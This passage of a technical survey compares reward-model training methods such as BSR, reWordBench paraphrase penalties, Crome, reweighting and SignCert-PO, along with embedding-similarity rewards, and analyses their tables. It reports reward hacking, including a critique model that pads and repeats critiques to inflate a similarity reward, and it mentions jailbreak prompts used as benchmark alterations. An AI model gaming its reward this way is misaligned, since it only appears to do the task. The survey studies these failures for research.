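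They also tried BT-Norm, a loss that divides the margin by $\sqrt{r_w^2+r_l^2}$, and it did worse than the standard loss in every test. The divided margin cannot exceed $\sqrt2$, so the model can never predict a choice with a probability above 0.80. NormBT, despite its similar name, changes only a pair's weight and does not limit the margin.

In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, BSR improved accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs but reduced it on the easy ones.

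| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

Hong and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile because earlier work found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how well a policy trained on the reward model performs. But the model in the first row is a public one from another team, so differences in training could explain part of the gap between it and the other rows. Among the three models that Hong and colleagues trained, the trade-off still grows with $\lambda$.

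Unlike Xie and colleagues, they also trained policies. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with BSR's reward model wrote responses averaging 1,337 in length, compared with 2,180 with the standard reward model. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that corrects for length, was only slightly higher, at 9.02 per cent compared with 8.41.

Other teams have had less success with this kind of penalty. Xie and colleagues found that BSR left Gemma's RewardBench average almost unchanged, at 72.23 compared with 72.25, and lowered its reasoning accuracy by 1 point. *BaseReward* (2025) tested a similar penalty, on the sum of the two rewards in each pair, in reward models for images and text, and left it out of the recommended recipe. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) trained the standard loss, NormBT and BSR on the same 99,926 pairs, with the same small network and three seeds each.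 This makes the methods easier to compare than they are across separate papers, although the study mainly examines how each loss responds to graded labels.

### Preserving the language model's representations

Another approach is to limit how much reward training changes the representations. A new reward head starts with random weights, so its first gradients can push the network's representations in arbitrary directions and damage what pretraining put there. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the original layer that predicts words and train it alongside the reward head. The total loss is

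$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{reward}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{text}}.$$

In the most reliable version, the text loss trains the model to give the chosen response a high probability, so its representations must stay useful for writing text as well as scoring it. This may preserve fine distinctions, such as the one between $j$ and $n$ in the faulty program, but the method does not control distances directly.

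Freezing the language model completely gave the worst results, even though it would preserve the model's representations best. With 400,000 training pairs, a frozen Gemma 2B reached 63.8 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs from the training collection, compared with 72.1 for standard training and 73.2 with the text loss. The text loss helped more on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness with different prompts and responses, where it raised accuracy from 73.4 to 79.8 per cent.

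Its effect on RewardBench's reasoning pairs varied widely with the base model, the amount of data and the type of reward head.

| Base model and training pairs | Standard loss | Text loss, linear head | Text loss, nonlinear head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.8 | 77.0 | 61.5 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 65.3 | 69.3 | 65.2 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 57.9 | 82.5 | 78.6 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 69.5 | 79.2 | 71.2 |

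A later replication in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) was less favourable. It compared the standard loss with the text loss on two 2-billion-parameter Gemma models, each with two training sets. The text loss raised the RewardBench average in three of the four settings, but it lowered reasoning accuracy in three, by 3.5 to 10.1 points. In the fourth, reasoning accuracy rose from 53.0 to 76.9.

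Yang and colleagues also reversed a quarter of the training labels at random. Policies trained against their reward model still improved according to a gold reward model, while those trained against the other reward models mostly got worse after an early peak. This is encouraging for ordinary annotation errors, and it suggests that combining the text loss with NormBT might offset some of NormBT's sensitivity to wrong labels. Random reversals are not enough to test this, however, because NormBT amplifies errors that are concentrated among close pairs.

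## What reward models treat as equivalent

NormBT changes how strongly training corrects a pair of responses, but not which responses should receive the same score. A reward model can err by changing the score when nothing relevant has changed (a false difference) or by keeping the same score when something decisive has changed (a false equivalence).

Suppose a prompt asks for a proof, and the original response is correct. A restatement in other words deserves the same score. A copy in which a plus sign has become a minus sign, so that the argument fails, deserves a much lower one. A reward model gives these scores:

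| Response | Change from the original | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original proof | None | 5.0 |
| Restatement | Most of the words | 4.2 |
| Faulty copy | One character | 4.9 |

The restatement loses 0.8 points even though its meaning is unchanged, while the faulty copy loses only 0.1. A developer who uses these scores to choose between the two would choose the faulty proof.

Both errors become more serious when a policy trains on the scores. If the reward model scores equivalent responses differently, the policy can raise its score by changing only the wording. If it gives the same score to two answers that differ only in sign, the policy has no incentive to get the sign right. Training with a KL penalty does not change the relative odds of two equally scored responses, so a policy that was equally likely to write either sign stays that way.

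Whether a change is relevant also depends on the prompt. If someone asks for an explanation of photosynthesis that a six-year-old can follow, rewriting a good answer in academic language may keep every fact but makes it too hard for the child. A sign error hardly matters if the prompt asks only for comments on the page layout. Two responses are therefore equivalent only relative to a prompt, and a rule that compares only their texts cannot determine whether they are equivalent.

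### Why smoothness is not enough

An obvious way to prevent false differences is to make the reward smooth, so that a small change in the representation can cause only a small change in score. For a linear reward head, the relevant bound is the one from the earlier example of two medicine instructions:

$$|r(x,y)-r(x,y')|=|w\cdot(h-h')|\le\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h-h'\rVert.$$

Suppose the correct proof and the faulty copy are at distance 0.1, and the developer wants a reward gap of 4 between them. The weight vector $w$ must then have a length of at least 40, which permits a gap of 40 at distance 1. A restatement that shares few words with the original could easily be that far away. If the developer instead limits the length of $w$ to 4, the restatement can lose at most 4 points, but the faulty copy can lose at most 0.4, which gives only a 60 per cent preference for the correct proof.

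The bound is only an upper limit on the reward gap, because the actual gap depends on direction. Let $w=(40,0)$, and let the wrong sign move the representation by $(0.1,0)$, which changes the reward by 4 points. A restatement that moves it by $(0,1)$ doesn't change the reward, although the move is ten times as long. A restatement that moves it by $(0.1,1)$ changes the reward by 4 points, as much as the wrong sign. Avoiding both errors requires irrelevant changes to move the representation at right angles to $w$ and decisive changes to move it along $w$. A smoothness limit can't ensure this, because it treats all directions alike.

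Limiting $w$ alone may not even make the reward smoother, because gauge freedom lets the network halve $w$ and double every representation.

The missing information has to come from another source, such as examples of irrelevant changes, examples of decisive changes, or a benchmark that contains both.

### Altering the inputs of a benchmark

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, measured false differences by altering the prompts and responses of RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. The alterations are of three kinds:

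- Controlled alterations follow a fixed template. Examples are ten quotation marks on each side of the text, spaces around the punctuation, a random web address at the end, or a prompt in a simple letter-substitution cipher.
- Naturalistic alterations imitate the noise in real inputs. They include paraphrases by a language model, repeated translation into Spanish and back, speech recognition errors, typing errors and a missing word.
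- Targeted alterations depend on the subject. In programming, one of them adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the faulty one. In safety, known jailbreak prompts surround the harmful request.

The test checks rankings rather than scores because exact equivalence is hard to achieve. Adding ten quotation marks arguably makes a response worse, so a lower score could be justified, but if both responses get the same quotation marks, the better one should still rank higher. This argument does not cover the comments in the programs, which differ between the two responses. For those, the test reasonably assumes that working code matters more than a misleading comment.

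Wu and colleagues tested ten leading public models from December 2024. Seven output a score and have 3 to 27 billion parameters. The other three, with 8 or 70 billion, read both responses and name the better one. All ten lost accuracy under the alterations, in many cases falling below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In RewardBench, correct mathematical answers always appear in a box, while wrong ones follow the heading "# Answer". Swapping the two formats could lower accuracy from over 95 per cent to 73. The best scoring model on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 alterations. Other alterations preserved the ranking but changed the scores a lot, which can still disturb reinforcement learning.

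Some of the lost accuracy may be justified, because some alterations change the text's meaning. For three naturalistic alterations, including the missing word, Wu and colleagues accepted a new text if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's. Every harmful rewrite in Frias's study of a similar check scored at least 0.83, so a threshold of 0.7 would probably accept a sentence that had lost its "not". One of the benchmark's examples turns "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark". But changes in meaning do not explain the losses from swapped formats or extra quotation marks.

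### Training paraphrases to score alike

Wu and colleagues also trained a more robust reward model. They started from responses with human ratings $s$, had the language model Llama 3 70B write a paraphrase $\tilde y$ of each response $y$, and minimised the average of

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

with $\alpha=10$. For a linear head, the second term equals $\alpha\,(w\cdot(h-\tilde h))^2$. It does not force a response and its paraphrase to have the same representation. It only pushes the difference between them towards a right angle with $w$, which is what the proof example required. The table shows ranking accuracy on the original pairs and on the altered ones, averaged over the alterations.

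| Category | Standard training, original → altered | With the paraphrase penalty, original → altered |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat-Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The paper emphasises that the penalty roughly halved the gap in accuracy between original and altered pairs on Chat-Hard, from 16.6 points to 8.7. More than half of that reduction came from a 4.2-point drop in accuracy on the original pairs, while accuracy on the altered pairs rose by 3.6 points. On safety, the penalised model was less accurate on both kinds of pair, so its smaller gap is not an improvement. Accuracy on the altered pairs is the better measure, and it rose by 3.2 to 4.3 points in the other three categories.

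Wu and colleagues distrust the original accuracy because a model can inflate it by exploiting accidental patterns, such as the boxed answers. This may explain some of the accuracy lost on the original pairs. The model could also have started treating different responses as equivalent. Chat-Hard contains pairs that differ subtly, and a model that has learned to ignore rewording might ignore some of those differences too. Testing the model on responses with a single planted error would show which explanation is right.

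The penalty also helped with alterations that were absent from training. Excluding paraphrases, it reduced the average drop from 15.9 to 8.3 points on chat and from 21.9 to 16.6 on reasoning. On Chat-Hard, it reduced the drop from 17.1 to 8.9 under the other alterations, but only from 6.6 to 6.4 under paraphrase.

The earlier calculation of how a correction transfers between pairs suggests a possible reason, which Wu and colleagues did not test. Let a paraphrase move the representation by $\delta$ and another alteration move it by $\delta'$. One gradient step of size $\eta$ on the penalty changes $w\cdot\delta'$ by

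$$-2\eta\alpha\,(w\cdot\delta)\,(\delta\cdot\delta').$$

Penalizing the score shift caused by paraphrasing also reduces the shift caused by stray punctuation if both alterations move the representation in similar directions and shift the score the same way. Both might move a response away from the polished text that reward models usually see. If an alteration moved the representation at right angles to the shift from every paraphrase, the penalty's effect on the reward head would not reduce that alteration's effect on the score.

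Wu and colleagues tested whether the robust model chose better responses by using it for best-of-64 sampling. Llama 3 70B judged the results and preferred the robust model's selections to the standard model's in up to 59 per cent of cases. When the selections were nearly equal in length, the rate was 58 per cent on one set of prompts and 57 per cent on another. For policies fine-tuned on the selected responses, it was 52 per cent, which is not statistically distinguishable from an even split with 100 to 250 comparisons. Llama had also written the training paraphrases, so the robust model may have learned some of Llama's preferences in wording.

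### Editing the qualities that matter

A paraphrase can change decisive content by accident, as Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, point out. Their method, Crome, adds two kinds of artificial pairs to the training data:

1. To prevent false equivalences, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer so that one quality gets better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
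2. To prevent false differences, the method attaches two answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answers the question, so their length and formatting should not matter. This step requires no rewriting.

For a tied pair whose scores differ by $\Delta$, the loss is $-\tfrac12[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)]$. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are 2 points apart. The paper's formula for the total loss has an extra minus sign in front of this term, presumably a misprint, which would drive tied scores apart.

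The table shows accuracy for a Bradley-Terry reward model built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, averaged over three runs. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. The reWordBench column uses the team's own reconstruction because the original benchmark had not been released.

| Training | Held-out training data | RewardBench | Chat-Hard only | Safety only | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
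| Standard | 74.6 | 79.1 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 61.5 |
| RRM | 74.8 | 83.5 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Crome | 74.0 | 85.5 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 69.8 |

Crome beat standard training by 8.3 points on the altered inputs, but it was also 6.3 points ahead on the original ones. Most of its advantage therefore comes from higher overall accuracy, especially on safety, rather than resistance to alterations. Unlike the paraphrase penalty, Crome improved robustness without lowering accuracy on RewardBench, although the two experiments used different data and base models. However, it scored 3.3 points lower than RRM on Chat-Hard.

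Crome also chose better responses. With 32 candidates per prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice to the standard model's in 45 per cent of cases and the reverse in 22 per cent, with ties in the rest. On harmful prompts, attacks succeeded 39.4 per cent of the time with Crome's choices and 42.1 per cent with the standard model's, up from between 32 and 33 per cent for both with two candidates. A larger set of candidates is more likely to include a response that the reward model overrates, and Crome reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

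The ties with unrelated questions do not guarantee that a reward model loses its bias on relevant answers. Suppose a model multiplies an answer's relevance by the sum of its quality and its length. Unrelated answers have zero relevance and all score 0, so the model satisfies every tie, yet it still rewards length whenever the answer is relevant. Ties do seem to help in practice, because every version of Crome with some kind of tie did better than the version with edited pairs alone.

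The method needs several language model calls for each original pair. It also keeps only the artificial pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks wrongly or with low confidence. These are the most informative pairs if their labels are correct, but the filter also favours mislabelled pairs. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that edits can be imperfect and that a kind of irrelevant feature not covered by the artificial pairs might still influence the score.

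### Reweighting the existing pairs

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) changes how much each existing pair of responses counts, rather than adding new responses, to reduce a bias measured by the benchmark RM-Bench. RM-Bench presents every response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct response has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the same style as the wrong one in Normal, and the less elaborate style in Hard, so a model that relies on style does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

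To choose the weights, the method estimates a susceptibility for each training pair, which measures how the loss on a part of the benchmark would respond if that pair counted more. The estimate comes from many slightly different versions of the trained reward model, all of which still fit the training data well. Suppose there are three such versions:

| Version | Loss on the training pair | Loss on Easy | Loss on Hard |
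|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Giving the pair more weight favours version 1, which has the lowest loss on Hard and the highest on Easy, so this pair teaches the model to rely less on style. In general, for a benchmark loss $\phi$, a pair's loss $\ell_j$ and the average training loss $L$, the susceptibility is

$$\chi_j(\phi)=-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\;\ell_j-L),$$

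where the covariance runs over the versions. Wang and colleagues then set a target, such as a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on Hard, and solve for the smallest change in the weights that would achieve it if the response were linear. When a weight comes out negative, they swap the chosen and rejected responses. With their main target this happened to 5.3 per cent of the 74,508 pairs.

The table shows the accuracy of a retrained 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, averaged over five seeds. The main target covers Easy, Normal and Hard as a whole, and the finer target sets them separately for five kinds of prompt.

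| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Main target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Finer target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With the main target, the score on Hard rose by 14.2 points and the score on Easy fell by 14.0. The score on Normal, where style can't help or hurt, fell by 1.5. This is roughly what would happen if the model had only lost a bonus for elaborate style. The reweighting reduced false differences, but the model became no better at distinguishing correct responses from wrong ones.

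The method also caused new errors. Some safety prompts sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The correct response answers them and the wrong one refuses. On the Easy version of these prompts, accuracy fell from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent. Wang and colleagues traced much of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which annotators had preferred a full answer to a short refusal. The method had treated these preferences as a bias towards length and cut the pairs' average weight to 0.27, but the length difference mattered here because refusals are short when they withhold the answer. Restoring the weights to 1 reduced the fall from 44.1 points to 13.3 and kept the gain on the Hard version.

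Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, and each target requires another training run. Developers can reuse the weights within a model family. The same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on a smaller Gemma 2 model and 13.6 on a larger one, but by only 2.8 (standard error 1.6) on a Llama model. The evaluation is not fully independent, because RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test, and RewardBench 2 was used to help choose the settings.

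More and better data can achieve far more than reweighting. Wang and colleagues quote results for an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose developers used 40 million pairs. It scored 97.6 on Easy, 96.9 on Normal and 93.5 on Hard. The high score on Normal means this model also recognises correct content much better, an improvement that reweighting did not achieve. However, few developers can collect that many pairs, and the two approaches can be combined.

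### Discounting fragile advantages

A developer who cannot retrain the reward model can still adjust how the policy learns from it. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose one such method, SignCert-PO. In the training they study, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, and a response's advantage is its score minus the group's average. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, so an advantage with the wrong sign teaches the policy the opposite of what it should learn.

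SignCert-PO computes how much the reward head would have to change to reverse the sign:

1. Let $d_j=h_j-\bar h$ be the difference between the representation of response $j$ and the group's average. The advantage is $A_j=w\cdot d_j$.
2. Changing $w$ by $u$ changes the advantage by $u\cdot d_j$, which is at most $\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert$.
3. The smallest change that can bring the advantage to zero therefore has length

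$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert d_j\rVert}.$$

The method multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of the error in $w$ that it guards against. Suppose $w=(1,0)$ and $\epsilon=0.5$. Responses P and Q both have an advantage of 2, but P differs from the group's average by $(2,0)$ and Q by $(2,10)$. P has $\Delta=1$, so its advantage falls to 1, while Q has $\Delta\approx0.196$, so its advantage falls to about $-3.1$.

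The policy therefore learns to avoid Q, although Q scored above average. SignCert-PO reverses doubtful updates rather than skipping them, so it can also reinforce an unusual response that scored below average. In each batch, it sets $\epsilon$ so that a chosen share of the responses falls below it. Ono and colleagues used a share of 0.4 in one comparison, which reverses two updates in five.

Since $A_j=w\cdot d_j$, the ratio $\Delta_j$ equals the length of $w$ times the absolute cosine between $w$ and $d_j$. It is small for responses that are unusual mainly in ways that don't affect the reward head's score. Like the cosines in earlier sections, this one depends on the coordinates. Dividing the second coordinate of every representation by ten changes no scores, but Q then differs from the average by $(2,1)$. With the same $\epsilon$, its adjusted advantage is 0.9, so the policy learns to write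 Q more often instead of less.

The table shows the percentage of the trained policies' responses that beat reference responses. A larger reward model judged the two smallest policies, and GPT-4.1 Nano judged the others.

| Task and policy | Before training | Standard method | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 |
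| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 |

On the instruction task, the standard method made both policies worse than before training, while SignCert-PO improved them. SignCert-PO adds almost no computing time, and its gains were largest where the reward model was small or had little training data. In the second row, another method reached 78.3. SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty, because both it and the standard method collapsed when the penalty was very small. Ono and colleagues tuned every method on the same kind of judgement they report, so the absolute figures may be somewhat high.

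A large $\Delta_j$ means that a small change to the head would not reverse the update, but the update may still be wrong. Ono and colleagues found that responses with larger values more often had the sign that the judge would have given them. However, if a reward model consistently favours length, long responses may lie almost exactly along $w$ and pass the test easily. The test also does not detect false equivalences. If the correct proof and the faulty copy have the same representation, they have the same advantage and the same $\Delta_j$, and the policy learns to write both.

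### Changes outside the list

Three of these methods need a person or a model to specify which changes are irrelevant or which qualities matter. SignCert-PO instead relies on an assumption about geometry.

| Method | What it treats as irrelevant or doubtful | What determines this |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase penalty | Rewording | The model that writes the paraphrases |
| Crome | Differences between answers to an unrelated question | The model that lists the relevant qualities, and the choice of question |
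| Reweighting | Length and formatting | The designers of the benchmark |
| SignCert-PO | Score differences that a small change to the head would reverse | The coordinates of the representation |

An irrelevant change can still move the score if it is not on the list used in training. Training sometimes generalises to unlisted changes, as the paraphrase penalty did, but it does not always work even for listed ones. Wang and colleagues' reweighting raised Hard accuracy on chat from 29.9 to 65.9 per cent but left it at 29 per cent on code, although the style changes were of the same kind. When a developer trains a policy on the scores, updates favour whatever still raises them. Removing the most familiar biases can therefore shift the policy's errors to features nobody has thought to test.

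It is worse if a relevant change gets onto the list, because the model then learns to ignore it. Take the request for an explanation that a six-year-old can follow, and suppose annotators rate a simple answer 4 and an academic restatement 0. A model trained on these ratings alone can fit both. If the developer also treats the two answers as paraphrases, with $\alpha=10$, training minimises

$$(r-4)^2+\tilde r^{\,2}+10\,(r-\tilde r)^2,$$

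where $r$ and $\tilde r$ are the scores of the simple and the academic answer. The minimum is at about 2.10 and 1.90, so the gap shrinks from 4 points to 0.19. Wu and colleagues reduced this risk by instructing the paraphrasing model to keep the style. The price is that their paraphrases contain few examples of the style changes that the reward model ought to ignore when a prompt does not ask for a style.

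A list of relevant qualities that depends on the prompt would avoid the dilemma. Crome partly does this by using a language model to list the relevant qualities for each question. If that list omits suitability for a six-year-old reader, no edited pair will cover it, and the reward model has to learn it from the original human choices.

A useful test would use the same prompts to measure whether a reward model wrongly changes the score of an equivalent response and whether it misses a difference that matters. Each correct response would come with a restatement that should keep its score and a version with one decisive error that should lower it. Some prompts would also ask for a particular style, and a restatement that breaks that request should lose points. A reward model could not pass this test by ignoring all small changes or by reacting to all of them.

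## Similarity and distance used as a reward

Developers can also compute a reward directly from an embedding, without a reward head or any human comparisons. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of reinforcement learning over long timescales, describe the usual formula, the cosine between an embedding of what the agent observes and an embedding of its goal. If $f$ is the encoder, $o_t$ the observation at step $t$ and $g$ an image or sentence that describes the goal, then

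$$r_t=\cos\big(f(o_t),f(g)\big).$$

The developer can then specify a new task by writing only a new sentence, but has to assume that closeness in the embedding space tracks progress. The cosine similarity must rise along the whole route, including any detours. If a robot has to walk away from a locked door to fetch the key, its camera images will probably match "the door is open" less and less well on the way. The cosine similarity must also stay reliable when an agent searches for ways to raise it.

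Even an accurate cosine similarity can reward the wrong behaviour if the agent receives it at every step. Suppose fully opening a drawer ends the episode with a reward of 0.30, while a half-open drawer gives 0.27 per step. With 20 steps left, the agent earns 5.4 by waiting beside the half-open drawer and 0.30 by opening it fully. Rewarding the change in cosine similarity avoids this because the total then depends only on the first and last observations, as in potential shaping.

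### Teaching a simulated body to kneel

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid robot with plain cosine similarity as the only reward. CLIP embedded each camera image and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and the reward was the cosine between the two embeddings. Each task was to hold a pose, so a reward for staying near the goal was suitable.

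| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, splits | 100% each |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |

For each task, one researcher watched 100 attempts by the policy with the highest CLIP reward among four training runs. An attempt counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the time. The researchers suspect that standing on one leg may be impossible for this robot because its feet are round. They attribute the other two failures to CLIP, since a robot with crossed arms looks much like one simply standing.

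The results depended heavily on the encoder and on how the simulation looked. The robot learned to kneel with the largest of four CLIP models, but its success rate with the other three was 0 per cent. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the success rate with the largest model was only 36 per cent. More realistic colours raised this to 91 per cent, and a better camera position raised it to 100. In a simpler task, where a car has to climb a hill, the cosine was highest near the top even with the original plain graphics. But it rose so unevenly along the slope that training failed until the researchers added realistic textures.

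Rocamonde and colleagues used the EPIC distance to compare CLIP's rewards with human labels, which were 1 for goal states and 0 for all others. With such labels, the distance depends only on the gap between the average cosines of goal and other states, relative to the overall spread. It does not measure whether the cosine rises on the way to the goal. The distance fell smoothly as model size increased, while success jumped from 0 to 100 per cent between the two largest models.

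Rocamonde and colleagues call these rewards "remarkably robust" when the model is large enough. The five successes give this some support, because the policies were trained to increase the cosine and the selected policy had increased it most. However, they leave robustness under stronger optimisation to future work, and all five successes used the same body and simulator.

### Comparing the goal with something else

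Much of the cosine similarity between an image and a sentence is unrelated to progress toward the goal. Every image of the humanoid matches "a humanoid robot" to some degree, whatever the pose. Several methods therefore compare the goal with an alternative.

Rocamonde and colleagues add a baseline sentence, such as "a humanoid robot". Let $\mathbf g$, $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf s$ be the embeddings of the goal, the baseline and the current image, all scaled to length 1. The reward becomes

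$$1-\tfrac12\big\lVert\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf s+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf s-\mathbf g\big\rVert^2,$$

where $L$ is the line through $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf g$. With $\alpha=0$ this is the ordinary cosine. With $\alpha=1$ only the image's position along that line counts, and everything at right angles to it disappears. Some of the discarded directions may be relevant to the task, so the researchers prefer intermediate values. These brought the rewards for kneeling closer to the human labels, but all the success rates in the table come from $\alpha=0$.

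*Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a reward based on how the scene changes. It subtracts the first image's embedding from the current image's, which cancels anything constant in the scene. The reward is the dot product of the result and the difference between the embeddings of the instruction and its opposite, such as "open microwave" and "close microwave".

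*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) instead converts the image's cosines with the goal and with a fixed list of other goals into probabilities. For example, with a temperature of 0.01, cosines of 0.28 with the goal and 0.25 and 0.24 with two alternatives give the goal a probability of 0.94. The agent receives a reward of 1 if this probability exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Above the threshold, raising the cosine further does not increase the reward, which removes one incentive for exploitation. However, the agent also gets no guidance before it crosses the threshold.

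### Progress on six short episodes

Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, measured directly whether such a reward rises along the way. They took images from successful robot episodes at 0, 33, 66 and 100 per cent completion and computed

$$\Phi=0.7\cos(\text{image},\text{goal sentence})-0.3\cos(\text{image},\text{first image}).$$

Across the six episodes, the score rose on 13 of the 18 steps from one stage to the next, and it rose on every step in only two episodes. In an alternative method, a language model described each image and a text encoder compared the description with the goal. Its score rose on at most 12 of the 18 steps, and the method took 400 times as long. The language model described one peg as "partially inserted" while it was still lying on the table.

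A difference of one step is no evidence that CLIP is better. Tossing a coin for each step would produce at least 13 rises about 5 per cent of the time, so the evidence that the score tracks progress at all is also weak. The score worked best on large visible changes such as an opening drawer. The peg was about 7 pixels wide in CLIP's input image, smaller than one of the 32-pixel patches into which the model divides the image.

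The score rose from the first image to the last in all six episodes, but the second term adds to the score whenever the last image differs from the first. The first image has a cosine of 1 with itself. If the last image has a cosine of 0.9 with it, the score rises by 0.03 even when the match with the goal sentence has not changed, and the test counted any rise above 0.001. Knocking the cube off the table would also change the image, so it could raise the score too. The main comparison includes no version without the second term, so it cannot show how much of the result comes from the goal.

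The full reward adds a completion bonus that grows as $\Phi$ passes 0.7, but with the formula above, $\Phi$ can exceed 0.7 only if the current image has a negative cosine similarity with the first, which is very unlikely for two views of the same scene. At $\Phi=0$, the printed settings give about 0.1 per cent of the full bonus. Either the experiments used other settings or the bonus did almost nothing. The paper gives two different default values for the bonus weight, so the settings may well have changed.

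Zhang and colleagues then added their reward to a hand-written one for a four-legged robot that had to walk to a target. The robot learned faster and more steadily than with the hand-written reward alone. This suggests their reward can supplement an existing one, but the comparison does not test whether it can replace one.

### Too many critiques

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similarity reward for text in which optimisation exposed a fault. The researchers trained a generative reward model, which writes a critique of two responses before naming the better one. Rewarding only the final choice is unreliable, because a model can choose correctly for bad reasons. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right response, its critique was still flawed 26 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore also rewarded similarity between the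 model's critique and a human one. They measured this similarity without embeddings, using a language model to extract the points in each critique and match them.

They first scored critiques by recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. This was the most accurate measure they tried on 49 critiques labelled as sound or flawed, with 46 classified correctly when Gemini did the matching. But it failed in training because the reward model learned to write too many critiques, which raised the reward while its benchmark scores fell.

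Recall does not penalize a critique for making extra points. Suppose the human made two points and a critique makes 40, including both of them. Its recall is 1, but its precision, the share of its points that match, is only 5 per cent. The F1 score, which is $2PR/(P+R)$ for precision $P$ and recall $R$, is then about 0.10. Wang and colleagues switched to F1 and gave the extra reward only when it exceeded 0.5.

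The model later learned to exploit F1 as well, by repeating the same critique. Its responses became very long, and the choices got worse while the similarity reward kept rising. The researchers do not explain how repetition raised the reward, but a matcher that counts repeated points would produce this effect. Suppose the human made two points, and the model's critique makes one that matches and three that don't, for an F1 of 0.33. If the model writes the matching point ten times and the matcher counts each copy, precision rises to 10 out of 13 and F1 to 0.61, enough for the extra reward. The researchers told the matcher to check for repetition first.

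None of the 49 test critiques came from a model that had learned to exploit recall, so testing on them could not have revealed the problem. A second model, which predicted the similarity reward for data without human critiques, had a similar problem. When the researchers left this predictor fixed, it became less accurate as the critiques changed during training. Updating it alongside the reward model kept its accuracy high.

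With these repairs, the similarity reward helped, but less than the paper reports. The paper reports that the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 64.8 per cent with the similarity reward and 61.6 per cent without it. But the seven printed scores for the model with the reward average 63.4, so the gain is 1.9 points rather than 3.2.

### Counting the steps to the goal

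Visual similarity can be a poor measure of progress toward a goal, even with a better encoder. A robot at the foot of a wall may see almost the same scene as a robot at the top, but the stairs may be at the other end of the building. Progress depends on the temporal distance $d(s,g)$, the smallest number of steps (or smallest expected number, if the outcomes of actions are random) in which an agent can get from state $s$ to goal $g$. Rewarding the decrease in this distance gives $+1$ for each step on a shortest route and less for any other step.

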